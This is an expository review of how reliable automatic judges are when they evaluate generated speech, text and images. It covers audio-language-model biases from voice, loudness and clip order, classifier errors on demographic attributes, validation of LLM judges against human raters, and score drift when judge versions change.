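Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, ran a counterfactual test on judges of spoken assistants. These judges listen to a user and decide which of two replies is better, and the answer can depend on how the user sounded. The researchers took 189 sentences, had a TTS model speak each in two emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote one suitable reply for each version. The judge received one recording at a time, along with both replies. Because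 the words are the same in both recordings, a judge that ignores the voice must choose the same reply both times and is right exactly once.

Without a hint, 11 models scored between 48% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. When the prompt told them to attend to emotion and tone, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65%. Seven students scored between 54% and 72% on the same task, so the best judge was about as good as a typical listener on these items.

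The researchers then gave the judge both recordings and both replies and asked it to match each reply to a recording. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 65% to 91%. If the judge's errors were independent noise, a second recording would raise accuracy to only about 71%. The larger jump may occur because the judge generally prefers one of the replies, perhaps the more sympathetic one. This preference would often decide the answer when there is one recording, but it can't when the judge must assign both replies. Two recordings with the same words also show the judge that the difference must be in the voice.

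To locate the failures, Miller and colleagues tested the two steps separately. In one test the judge named the user's emotion, and in the other it read what the emotion was and chose a reply. Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong reply from the recording on 26% of the items where it had passed both tests. A judge can therefore score well on emotion recognition and still not use the emotion when it compares replies.

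The second set consisted of conversations of about ten turns in which the user became frustrated at one of two points. The better reply addressed whatever had gone wrong just before. People could plainly hear the frustration and scored between 88% and 94%, while the judges scored between 47% and 55%, whether or not they were given a hint. These conversations are closer to what a deployed assistant's judge would have to assess. The user's voice was synthetic, but when the researchers repeated the single-sentence test with human speech, the models failed in almost the same pattern.

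*PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) measures a further difficulty for judges, which arises when the two clips contain different words. The benchmark has 5,175 pairs of human recordings. For each pair, the judge chooses the clip that better fits an instruction about style, speaking rate, emphasis, age or gender, or answers that both fit equally well. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows accuracy on style, such as whispering or sounding confused.

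| Judge | Same words in both clips | Different words | One clip fits better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.0% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 36.6% | 79.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 66.2% | 26.4% | 69.0% | 3.8% |
| SpeechJudge-7B | 65.6% | 21.5% | 63.4% | 1.7% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the text when they judge style. The published figures support a weaker conclusion, because the models almost never recognised ties, and ties were more common among the pairs with different words. SpeechJudge-7B got 1.7% of ties right but 65.6% of same-word pairs, so ties must make up at most about 38% of the same-word pairs and at least 54% of the others. If the same-word pairs contained no ties, Gemini's accuracy on pairs with a clear winner would be about 84% with the same words and 74% with different words, a difference of ten points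 instead of 47.

The failure on ties is serious by itself because two versions of a TTS system often have no real difference between them, and a judge that always picks a winner will report one anyway.

### Richer sentences, louder clips and the order of the clips

Words can also influence a judge that was asked only about sound quality. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six judges built on audio-language models, five of which can compare two clips. One test used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one plain and one more elaborate, spoken by the same TTS system in the same voice. All five preferred the elaborate sentence, on average 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Fifteen listeners preferred it 55% of the time on a sample of 18 pairs, which is consistent with no preference.

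Length doesn't explain the result. When the researchers padded the plain clip with silence or repeated its speech, the judges preferred the altered clip less than half the time. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro not to let length influence its answer lowered its preference for elaborate sentences only from 70.1% to 69.5%.

They also made clips 6 decibels louder without changing anything else. The five judges preferred the louder clip 54% to 62% of the time, and listeners preferred it 61% of the time. Because the judges share this bias with people, comparing them with listeners would never expose it. Setting all clips to the same loudness before judging would fix this.

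Emotion can be an irrelevant cue in judgments of speech quality. Huo and colleagues had listeners and automatic judges compare a neutral and an emotional recording of the same sentence by the same speaker and choose the one that sounded better. Listeners chose the sad recording only 22% of the time, and the judges chose it 40% of the time. For happy speech, the figures were 41% for listeners and 53% for judges. A TTS system that learns to sound convincingly sad may therefore get lower quality scores from both people and automatic judges, so a drop in score after emotional training doesn't necessarily mean the audio got worse.

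The judges' written explanations were little help in finding these biases. In the loudness test, the explanations the researchers checked never used words such as "loud" or "volume". They referred to prosody and naturalness, as they did for nearly every other pair.

The order of the clips also affects the judges' choices. In the emotion comparisons, swapping the two clips changed how often the judges chose the same recording by 10 to 80 percentage points, depending on the judge. Researchers usually present each pair in both orders and average the answers. This stops a preference for the second clip from favouring one system, but it can't make a judge useful if its choice depends only on position. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position in every pair when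 the two clips were joined into one recording, so its score averaged over both orders was exactly 50%.

### Extracting the style before judging

If a judge is distracted by the words, one remedy is to turn the voice into a written label first, using a model trained to ignore the words. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, built such a judge to score, from 1 to 5, how well a spoken reply suits a spoken query. It works in three steps:

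1. Speech recognition software transcribes the query and the reply.
2. Separate models label the speaker's age, gender, emotion and sarcasm in the query, and another describes the reply's tone in words.
3. A language model that receives only this text assigns the score.

For the second step, Yang and colleagues used a method they call PolyTone training, in which the labelling models learn from speech that TTS and voice-conversion systems generated by rendering each sentence in several styles. Since the same words occur with different labels, a model can't learn to infer the label from the words.

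Three experts scored replies to 200 queries in each of four categories (age, gender, emotion and sarcasm). The table gives the Pearson correlation between each judge's scores and the experts' scores, and the average covers all four categories.

| Judge | Emotion | Sarcasm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-audio, listening directly | 0.612 | 0.541 | 0.618 |
| Predicted labels, without PolyTone training | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.701 |
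| Predicted labels, with PolyTone training | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.723 |
| True labels for the query | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| True labels for the query, no information on the reply's tone | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.757 |

Labelling the query first raised the average correlation from 0.618 to 0.723, and perfect labels would raise it to 0.776. PolyTone training accounts for only 0.022 of the gain. The wide range of quality among the replies raises all the correlations. Experts gave the deliberately bad replies an average of 1.3 out of 5 and the best system an average of 4.5.

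The last row shows that the remedy has limited use for a team that judges generated voices. A judge with no information on how the reply sounded reached an average of 0.757, so most of the agreement comes from deciding whether the reply's words suit the user's mood. Adding a description of the reply's tone raised the average by only 0.019. Replacing that description with an emotion label lowered it to 0.731, below the score with no information on tone. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reassuring or apologetic tone doesn't fit the usual emotion categories.

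The judge also depends on its labels, and giving it the recording as well may not help. Park and colleagues tested this with 240 acted recordings from RAVDESS and a written description of each that included an emotion label. When the label was the prediction of the classifier emotion2vec+, five of six audio-language models scored 80%, the same as the classifier itself. When the researchers deliberately inserted wrong labels and also supplied the recording, five of the six scored 10% or less, although one of those five, Gemini 3 Flash, had reached 47% from the recording alone. The other model, Audio Flamingo 3, scored 38%, and it was the best of the six at recognising emotion without help.

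When given a wrong label for the spoken *language*, four of the six models still answered correctly at least 97% of the time. These four could identify the language almost perfectly without a label. Models seem to reject a wrong label when they can easily identify the attribute themselves and to copy it when they can't, and emotion is harder to identify than language. A label-first judge of synthetic speech will therefore repeat the classifier's mistakes, including those caused by the shift from human to synthetic voices.

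### The speaker's gender, age, accent and language

An emotion classifier can make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. Researchers have worked on gender bias in emotion recognition since at least 2019, and *EMO-Bias* (2024) was an early attempt to evaluate social bias in these classifiers on a large scale. *CO-VADA* (2025) proposes adding altered voices to the training data to reduce bias. In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) fine-tuned two modern speech encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, on the acted recordings of CREMA-D and found indications of gender bias in both.

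Demographic parity, a standard measure of fairness, requires the classifier to assign a label such as "angry" equally often to each group. Equalised odds, another standard measure, requires the same recall, *r*, and false-alarm rate, *f*, in each group. These two rates decide whether a comparison between two TTS systems is fair, so a classifier that satisfies equalised odds for men and women can compare a system with male voices to one with female voices. Demographic parity doesn't ensure this, since one group's clips may really sound angry more often. Ogunnubi and colleagues argue that such measures often overlook the joint dependency between demographic attributes and a classifier's predictions. Their measure models the joint relationship between those attributes and the classifier's errors, and estimates how much each attribute contributes to the bias.

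A judge can be more accurate for one group than another without being biased. If the women in a collection act anger more clearly than the men, listeners will also recognise it more often in the women, and a good judge should reproduce that difference. Testing for bias therefore requires listeners' labels for each group, though the listeners may be biased too.

Changing the speaker while holding the emotion fixed is harder than changing the volume, because two actors never deliver a sentence identically. Voice-conversion software can put one performance into another voice, but it may weaken the emotion. A team that uses it has to confirm with listeners that the emotion is equally clear in both voices.

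The evidence on gender and accent is more reassuring for judges based on audio-language models, though it is narrow. Huo and colleagues found no stable preference for a particular gender or accent among their judges. They warn that this doesn't guarantee fairness, because all the clips were in English and the synthetic voices copied only ten speakers. Emotion classifiers tend to lose accuracy in an unfamiliar language, as in *EmoTale*, but the recordings in different languages there also differed in actors and methods, so the effect of language can't be isolated.

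Accent can also influence the system under evaluation, and a judge with its own accent bias would make the two effects hard to separate. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) avoids this by giving the judge only the text of the question and the answers. Speech models answered the same questions asked in six accents by male and female speakers, and a language model then compared the answers for helpfulness, respect and assumed competence. This works because the suspected bias is in the wording of the answers, but the method can't be used to judge the voice itself.

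### When a bias cancels and when it reverses the order

Suppose a judge assigns the target label more often when a clip has a certain cue, such as a low voice, whatever the emotion. Let *b* be the increase and *s* the share of a system's clips that have the cue. The expected score from the first section becomes:

*q* = *f* + (*r* − *f*) · *p* + *b* · *s*

For two systems A and B, the gap is:

*q*(B) − *q*(A) = (*r* − *f*) · (*p*(B) − *p*(A)) + *b* · (*s*(B) − *s*(A))

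If both systems have the cue equally often, the last term is zero and the bias cancels. The scores are still wrong, but the ranking is right on average. The ranking reverses when the last term favours the worse system and is larger than the true difference.

If a judge labels 80% of angry clips and 10% of other clips as angry (*r* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1), and a low voice raises both rates by 10 percentage points (*b* = 0.1), the judge can rank the worse system first. Suppose system A produces angry speech in 50% of its clips and system B in 55%. If all of A's voices are low but only 40% of B's are, A scores 55% and B scores 52.5%. If both use the same low voices, A scores 55% and B scores 58.5%. A team can measure *b* with a counterfactual test and then work out how large a true difference the bias could hide.

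Giving both systems the same sentences and the same reference voices therefore removes much of the danger. This control fails if the judge responds to the cue more strongly in one system's speech than in the other's, so the counterfactual test should be run on each system separately.

Giving both systems the same sentences also does little to help a judge that mostly follows the words. If the words decide the label for 80% of clips and the voice decides it for the rest, the words favour neither system, but the expected gap between the systems shrinks to a fifth of its size. The team then needs about 25 times as many clips to detect it. In Corrêa and colleagues' study, for example, listeners recognised the intended emotion far more often in F5-TTS's clips than in StyleTTS2's, but on the sentences that named an emotion, each audio-language model scored the three TTS systems within four points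 of each other.

Spoken assistants each compose their own replies, so the words differ from one system to the next. A judge that gives elaborate sentences higher scores will then rate the wordier assistant higher even if its voice is worse. To compare only the voices, a team can have every system speak the same replies.

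## The same method in text and images

Researchers can test a review generator the way they test an emotional voice, using a sentiment classifier as the judge. The usual score for control over sentiment, formality and emotion in text is the share of outputs that a classifier gives the requested label. Researchers use a similar count to check whether generated images show a requested hair colour or age.

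Text is easier to judge than speech in one respect, because there is no tone of voice that could conflict with the words. But a classifier can still confuse a genre with the attribute it is meant to detect, as Yu and colleagues' sentiment classifier may have done, or misjudge the attribute itself, as the external formality classifier for *Mix and Match* did.

### Metrics for emotional text

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Emotional Text Generation in LLMs* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) compared 13 automatic metrics with people's ratings of emotional text from five language models. The best metric was an emotion recognition score, which had a correlation above 0.99 with the human ratings. It was calculated with OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano and one worked example in the prompt. Another metric, the emotion absolute score, used the same model but correlated negatively with the ratings,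 so choosing a generator by that score would tend to favor the one people rated lower.

A correlation above 0.99 is higher than people usually reach with each other. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), two annotators rated the emotional expressiveness of generated text from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.826. By the human-ceiling formula, even a perfect judge would correlate at only about 0.95 with the average of two such annotators. The 0.99 was therefore probably calculated from averages over many texts. If it was calculated from one average for each of the five models, the true correlation could be as low as 0.85. Picking the best of 13 metrics on a single set of ratings also favours a metric that scored well partly by chance.

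The annotators' agreement of 0.826 is well above the 0.596 between two people rating speaking styles in Chiang and colleagues' study, so emotion may be easier to agree on in writing than in a voice. The steering study used GPT-4o as its judge and cites a correlation of 0.773 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to justify treating GPT-4o as an objective proxy for people. This is weak support, because two language models may agree because both respond to emotional vocabulary, whether or not readers find the text moving.

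Advice on which metric to use has changed quickly. In a 2025 workshop paper, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste recommended embedding-based evaluation as a practical and scalable alternative to existing methods. In their 2026 comparison, they ranked a language model first and recommended lighter metrics for teams that can't run one. In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Lefever and Hoste (2026) note that language models do well on tests of understanding emotion, but that how faithfully they can write emotional text is less well understood. A team therefore can't assume that a generator that understands emotion will also convey it.

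Agreement is much worse for creativity. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares automatic metrics with people's ratings of stories and finds that most of the correlations are negligible. On some measures, an LLM judge gave the maximum score to every story written by a language model. The researchers had to leave those measures out because a correlation can't be calculated for a constant score, so the published correlations omit some of the judge's least useful scores.

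### Earlier work on style and dialect

Researchers who study style transfer, the rewriting of a text in another style, examined such metrics several years earlier. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir and colleagues (2019) separately scored how far the style had changed, whether the content had survived and whether the result read naturally. They measured the change in style by comparing a classifier's probabilities before and after the rewrite, and this matched people's judgments better than the usual classifier score. In *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, Briakou and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison with people's judgments to formality in four languages and found several metrics that correlated well with them.

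Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied toxicity classifiers, which label abusive text. They found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The human labels were already biased, and annotators called such tweets offensive less often when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. A classifier that copies the original annotators will agree with them, so comparing the two can miss the bias they share. The audio judges and listeners likewise shared a preference for louder clips.

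Larger language models still show dialect bias. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A team that compares two chatbots on toxicity therefore needs to check whether one writes in a dialect more often than the other.

### Labelling what happens in a chat

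Researchers also use language models to label behaviour in conversations. Two validations from 2026 gave very different results.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, asked 162 people to do three tasks with a chatbot. Beforehand, they described the chatbot to some participants as better or worse than it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled each user message as "directive" (ordering the chatbot to do something) or "collaborative" (building on its last reply). Because people wrote these messages, unfamiliar generated text can't explain the judge's errors.

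In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about an invented user and asked for personal texts such as a dating profile. Claude Opus 4.7 listed every claim the texts made about the user and classified each as grounded in the facts, a reasonable inference from them, a stereotype or a fabrication.

| | Users' messages | Claims about users |
|---|---|---|
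| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Sample | 100 messages, balanced over the judge's two labels and the three tasks | 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's four labels |
| Human labels | Three annotators | One annotator |
| People with each other (kappa) | 0.506 | Not measured |
| Judge with people (kappa) | 0.269 overall, 0.199 to 0.395 by task | 0.863 for four classes, 0.900 for supported or unsupported |

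Some categories need more interpretation than others. To label a claim, an annotator checks it against three sentences. For example, if a software engineer has mentioned nothing about their home, the claim that they live in a modern, functional apartment is a stereotype. A message to a chatbot often both gives an order and builds on the last reply, so the annotator has to decide which purpose is the main one.

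Interpretation explains only part of the low score. Morabito and colleagues treat the annotators' 0.506 as the limit for their classifier, but the classifier is scored against the majority of three annotators, which makes fewer errors than an individual annotator, so it could score higher. If each annotator independently mislabelled about 14% of messages, two of them would agree at a kappa of about 0.5. A perfect classifier would then reach about 0.89 against the majority, and a fourth annotator about 0.63. Their classifier's 0.269 is far below both.

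The sampling explains little of the difference, because both studies drew equal numbers from each of the judge's labels. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.269 means that the classifier matched the majority on about 63 of the 100 messages. Across tasks, kappa ranged from 0.199 to 0.395, which corresponds to about 60% to 70% agreement. With some 33 messages per task, that is a difference of roughly three messages, which is no evidence that one task was easier to label than another.

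Sun and colleagues sampled equally from the judge's four labels, which could have inflated its agreement with the annotator by including many easy claims. The annotator confirmed 99 of the 100 claims the judge had labelled grounded. But kappa is still 0.86 when the four labels are weighted by their shares of all the claims.

The information given to each judge probably matters more. Sun and colleagues' judge had all the relevant evidence, which was the three facts, and was explicitly told not to treat the user's request as evidence. The annotator saw the same facts and request, though the judge also received the whole response and the user's true profile, which it needed for a separate accuracy check. Morabito and colleagues' classifier saw the user's message and at most 400 characters of the reply before it, so it could miss context that the message relied on. It was also a smaller model,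 chosen to keep close to 10,000 calls affordable. Because the two studies differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

Sun and colleagues' high kappa measures agreement with only one person. A second annotator might have distinguished stereotype from fabrication differently, and that distinction accounted for 13 of the 41 disagreements. The judge was not one of the 12 models it scored, but its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was included and had the second-lowest rate of unsupported claims. Because the validation pools all the models, it can't rule out that the judge is lenient toward its own family.

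Morabito and colleagues argue that their classifier's errors could only shrink the differences between groups, because it wasn't given the researchers' descriptions of the chatbots. That is true only if it made errors equally often in every group. On one task, people who expected a weak chatbot wrote longer messages than people who expected a strong one. If the classifier tends to label long messages as collaborative, it would exaggerate the difference between those groups, even without the descriptions.

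In the same study, GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5, and three people rated 54 submissions from each task. The tasks were recreating a target picture, writing a job application message and inventing funny phrases from sets of letters. The table shows the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the raters' average, alongside the correlations that the human-ceiling formula predicts for a fourth human rater and for a perfect judge.

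| Task | Two raters | Fourth rater, predicted | Perfect judge, predicted | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target picture | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Application message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5's correlation with the raters is 0.301 and the raters' correlation with each other is 0.298. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But GPT-5 had an easier comparison, because it was compared with the average of three raters, which is less noisy than a single rater. GPT-5 did at least as well as another person would on the picture task, where raters could see the target, and probably worse on the other two. With 54 submissions, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 to 0.3 either way.

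### Gender, race and glasses in generated pictures

Image generators often draw men when asked for a chief executive and women when asked for a nurse. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) adjust a generator's internal activations so that such prompts produce a more even mix of people. They measure success by the parity gap, the average distance between each group's share of the pictures and an equal share.

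Studies of generated images usually use CLIP as the judge. CLIP is a model trained on pictures and captions that gives a picture and a matching sentence similar embeddings. To classify a picture, researchers compare its embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a male" and "A photo of a female" and choose the closest. The method is popular because it doesn't require training a classifier for the task.

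To test the judge, two members of the laboratory labelled 600 pictures from the generators SDXL and SANA. Half came from the steered versions, and the annotators didn't know which. They could mark a picture as uncertain. Each row of the table covers 100 pictures, and a range gives the two annotators' figures. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender and glasses and 20% of the time for the five racial categories.

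| Attribute and generator | Annotators with each other (kappa) | CLIP with annotators | GPT-4o with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, SDXL | 0.98 | 97–98% | 99–100% |
| Gender, SANA | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Glasses, SDXL | 0.98 | 68–69% | 98–99% |
| Glasses, SANA | 1.00 | 88% | 100% |
| Race, SDXL | 0.71 | 53–54% | 83–95% |
| Race, SANA | 0.73 | 48–55% | 86–95% |

Any of the judges was good enough for gender, as the annotators perceived it in the picture. Glasses are just as easy for people to judge, but CLIP performed much worse on them. Gaintseva and colleagues attribute this to the sentences CLIP compares with the picture. "A photo of a person" is also true of a person in glasses, and CLIP tends to score the more general sentence higher. On a larger set of about 1,500 SDXL pictures labelled by GPT-4o, CLIP found only 48% of the faces with glasses, while BLIP, which answers a direct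 question about a picture, found 97%. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore used BLIP as the judge for glasses.

People also find race harder to label. The annotators gave the same label to about 79% of SDXL's pictures, while GPT-4o matched one of them on 95% and the other on 83%. If GPT-4o's labels were all correct and the annotators made independent mistakes, both annotators would be right on 0.95 × 0.83 = 79% of the pictures, which matches how often they agreed. But the figures would be much the same if GPT-4o and one annotator divided the categories in the same way. A third annotator would help decide between these explanations.

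CLIP's errors on race changed the study's main result. Of the faces that GPT-4o labelled white, CLIP recognised only 26% of those from SDXL and 5% of those from SANA as white, often labelling the others Latino or Asian. The unsteered generators produce mostly white people, so CLIP made the most errors on their pictures, which hid much of the imbalance.

| SDXL, race | Parity gap before steering | After steering | Reduction |
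|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP labels | 0.145 | 0.095 | 35% |
| GPT-4o labels | 0.243 | 0.085 | 65% |

Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that CLIP underestimates how well their method works for every attribute. Their figures support this in most cases, but for age on SANA the reduction is slightly larger with CLIP (76%) than with GPT-4o (74%). The larger comparison also left out pictures that GPT-4o marked as uncertain, about one in five for race. People would probably disagree most about those pictures.

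The human labels are stronger evidence for GPT-4o as a judge than for the steering method. According to the annotators' labels, the share of women in SANA's pictures fell from 36% to 24% after steering, further from the 50% target. Each percentage is based on 50 pictures across eight professions, too few to measure the balance within any one profession.

### Attributes without a clear boundary

The glasses test had a clear answer for almost every picture, but many attributes are a matter of degree. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) tested how consistently people label such attributes. CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, from "eyeglasses" to "oval face". Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the pictures, and the researchers sorted the attributes into three bands by how often the annotators agreed: at least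 95%, between 85% and 95%, and 85% or less. They expected more detailed definitions to reduce the disagreement.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, used these bands to study a classifier that judged generated faces. They used CelebA to train generators that take no prompt, then labelled real and generated faces with the same classifier, which had learned from CelebA's labels. For each attribute, they took the difference between the shares of real and generated faces labelled as having it.

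They found that the size of the difference depends on where the classifier draws its boundary. The classifier gives each picture a score and answers "yes" above a threshold *t*. If all the scores rise by a small amount *δ*, the pictures that change label are those that were just below the threshold:

change in share ≈ *δ* · *f*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the density of scores at the threshold, meaning how crowded that part of the scale is. With *δ* = 0.3, 3% of the pictures cross the threshold if the density is 0.1, and 0.3% cross if it is 0.01. Few faces are halfway between wearing glasses and not wearing them, but many are halfway between young and not young.

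Zhang and colleagues called an attribute spectrum-based if the density at the threshold was above 0.01. On CelebA, the average difference between generated and real faces fell to 3.25 percentage points for these attributes and 0.71 for the others. On DeepFashion, a collection of clothing pictures, the differences were 4.73 and 0.98 points.

So a slight difference in the look of generated pictures can seem like a change in their content. BigGAN, an older type of generator, had larger differences than the best diffusion model at similar measured image quality, and its pictures also looked more washed out. The classifier may have responded to the washed-out look rather than to a real change in how many faces were young. Only human labels for the generated faces could show which it was.

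The CelebA classifier's accuracy also varies by attribute. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Attribute | Spectrum-based | Classifier accuracy | Always the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | No | 99.6% | 93% |
| Male | No | 98.4% | 57% |
| Pale skin | No | 96.4% | 96% |
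| Mouth slightly open | Yes | 93.1% | 52% |
| Smiling | Yes | 92.2% | 52% |
| Big lips | Yes | 76.6% | 85% |
| Oval face | Yes | 70.9% | 72% |

The classifier is less accurate on big lips and oval faces than always answering "no" would be. Training gave extra weight to the rarer answer, so the classifier outputs "yes" more often than it would if trained only for accuracy. Its 96.4% accuracy on pale skin is hardly better than always answering "no" would achieve. The average accuracy over all 40 attributes, 91.7%, does not show either problem.

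### Where human agreement is a poor guide

Judges generally agree best with people on attributes that people can see clearly. GPT-4o was almost perfect on gender and glasses but less so on race, and GPT-5 matched the raters more closely on a visible target than on humour. This is partly because people agree more with each other on visible attributes, which raises the limit on how closely a judge can agree with them. A judge can still do badly where that limit is high, as CLIP did on glasses.

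Zhang and colleagues found that their two groups of attributes largely match the human bands. They chose the density threshold of 0.01 partly to fit those bands, so the match isn't an independent test, and it has exceptions. People agreed at least 95% of the time on whether a mouth was slightly open, but CelebA's own labels for this attribute contain many errors. A classifier trained on those labels learns the errors, and testing it against the same labels doesn't reveal them. By contrast, people often disagreed about pale skin, yet few of the classifier's scores fell near the decision threshold, so a judge's confidence doesn't prove that the attribute is clear.

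Similarity to the judge's training data matters as well, but the image studies give mixed evidence on how much. Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model with no training on CelebA's labels, averaged 77.4% accuracy on the real photographs, against 91.7% for the classifier trained on them. It scored below 70% on attributes such as "attractive", "young" and "pointy nose", where the right answer depends on CelebA's conventions. But GPT-4o and BLIP recognized glasses in generated images well without training for the task. Emotion classifiers did far worse on synthetic speech.

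CLIP's accuracy on glasses was 68% for SDXL images and 88% for SANA images, so its error rate varied with the generator, as emotion2vec's did. Gaintseva and colleagues had no matching set of real photographs, so their study can't separate errors caused by the images being generated from errors CLIP would also make on real photographs.

Close agreement on individual pictures doesn't guarantee a correct comparison between generators. On SDXL, BLIP and GPT-4o gave the same label for glasses on 94.4% of pictures and almost the same reduction in the parity gap (69% and 70%). On SANA they agreed on 97.4% of pictures, but the reductions were 25% and 39%. BLIP found every pair of glasses that GPT-4o reported on SANA, but it also reported glasses on about 5% of the faces without them. These mistakes all went in one direction, so they didn't cancel out when Gaintseva and colleagues compared the steered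 generator with the original.

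## How judges drift, and what happens when generators are trained against them

Most of the studies so far compared a judge with people only once, but a judge's agreement with people can fall over time. This is called judge drift, and it has three causes. The company that hosts a judge can update or withdraw it. New generators can produce outputs unlike those researchers used to check the judge. A team can also train its generator to raise the judge's score, which rewards outputs the judge overrates as well as real improvements.

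### When the judge itself changes

Many researchers measure toxicity with Perspective API, an online service that rates how likely a text is to seem rude or disrespectful. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, retrains the model without announcing every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect on published results by re-scoring RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text prompts that its creators had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

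HELM, a public leaderboard that covered 37 language models at the time, kept the toxicity score each model received when it joined, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When HELM had been running for only about six months, re-scoring the saved outputs changed the share of toxic text for 13 models and led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

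Copying scores from earlier papers causes the same problem. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same outputs a few months later. A new method that scored 28% on the newer version of the classifier would look better than UDDIA if compared with the published score, but worse if compared with the re-scored one.

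According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective service ends on 31 December 2026. After that, anyone comparing a new model with an old Perspective result will need the old model's outputs and another judge to score both models.

Language models used as judges change even more often. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. In all five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same provider, the average mark shifted between versions, by up to 133 points. Correlation with human marks is a poor way to detect such a shift. All 12 judges had correlations with human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average marks of the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points.

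A judge can also become unavailable in the middle of a project. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent's run that was scored in March with a version of Gemini its developers could no longer use in July. The version that replaced it gave the same run 77.27% instead of 80.39%. A team comparing March and July scores could have mistaken that three-point drop for a decline in the agent.

A judge can drift when the software around the model changes, even if the model stays the same. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge labelled the same answers differently a day later. The likely cause was that the command-line program used to reach Gemini had updated itself and now added about 520 tokens before the researchers' prompt.

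### Pinning the version and re-scoring a reference set

Version pinning means fixing the exact release of the judge, along with its prompt, settings and software. It is easiest with a classifier that a team runs on its own computers, such as emotion2vec, because the team can keep a copy of the file. A team can request a dated release of a hosted model, but only until the provider withdraws it.

Pinning a language model's version doesn't make its answers repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet gave rankings that varied from run to run. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how much of an apparent version change is this kind of noise. When they used judges to pick the best 30% of a set of research proposals, replacing Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 changed 37% of the selection, but running the same version twice also changed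 about 25% of it.

When a team has to change judges, it can score a fixed set of saved outputs with both the old judge and the new one. Suppose last year's TTS system scored 58% for anger with the old classifier, and this year's scores 52% with a new one. If the new classifier gives last year's saved clips 49%, this year's system is three points ahead on the same classifier.

Subtracting the average shift is not always enough. Zhang and Yang compared adjacent versions of three open models on the same proposals and found a different kind of change in each.

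| What changed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most scores moved in the same direction | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scores using the reference set |
| The order of the proposals | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Re-score all the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| The scores stopped distinguishing proposals | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

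Mistral's written explanations still described each proposal individually, so reading a few of them would not have exposed the failure. Gemma's change was probably an improvement, because the newer version separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better, but it meant that old and new scores could not be compared.

A reference set can be small if the shift is large. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100. The set also has to resemble the material being evaluated. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the newer judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on their specially built set of 48 proposals and by 0.73 on the wider collection.

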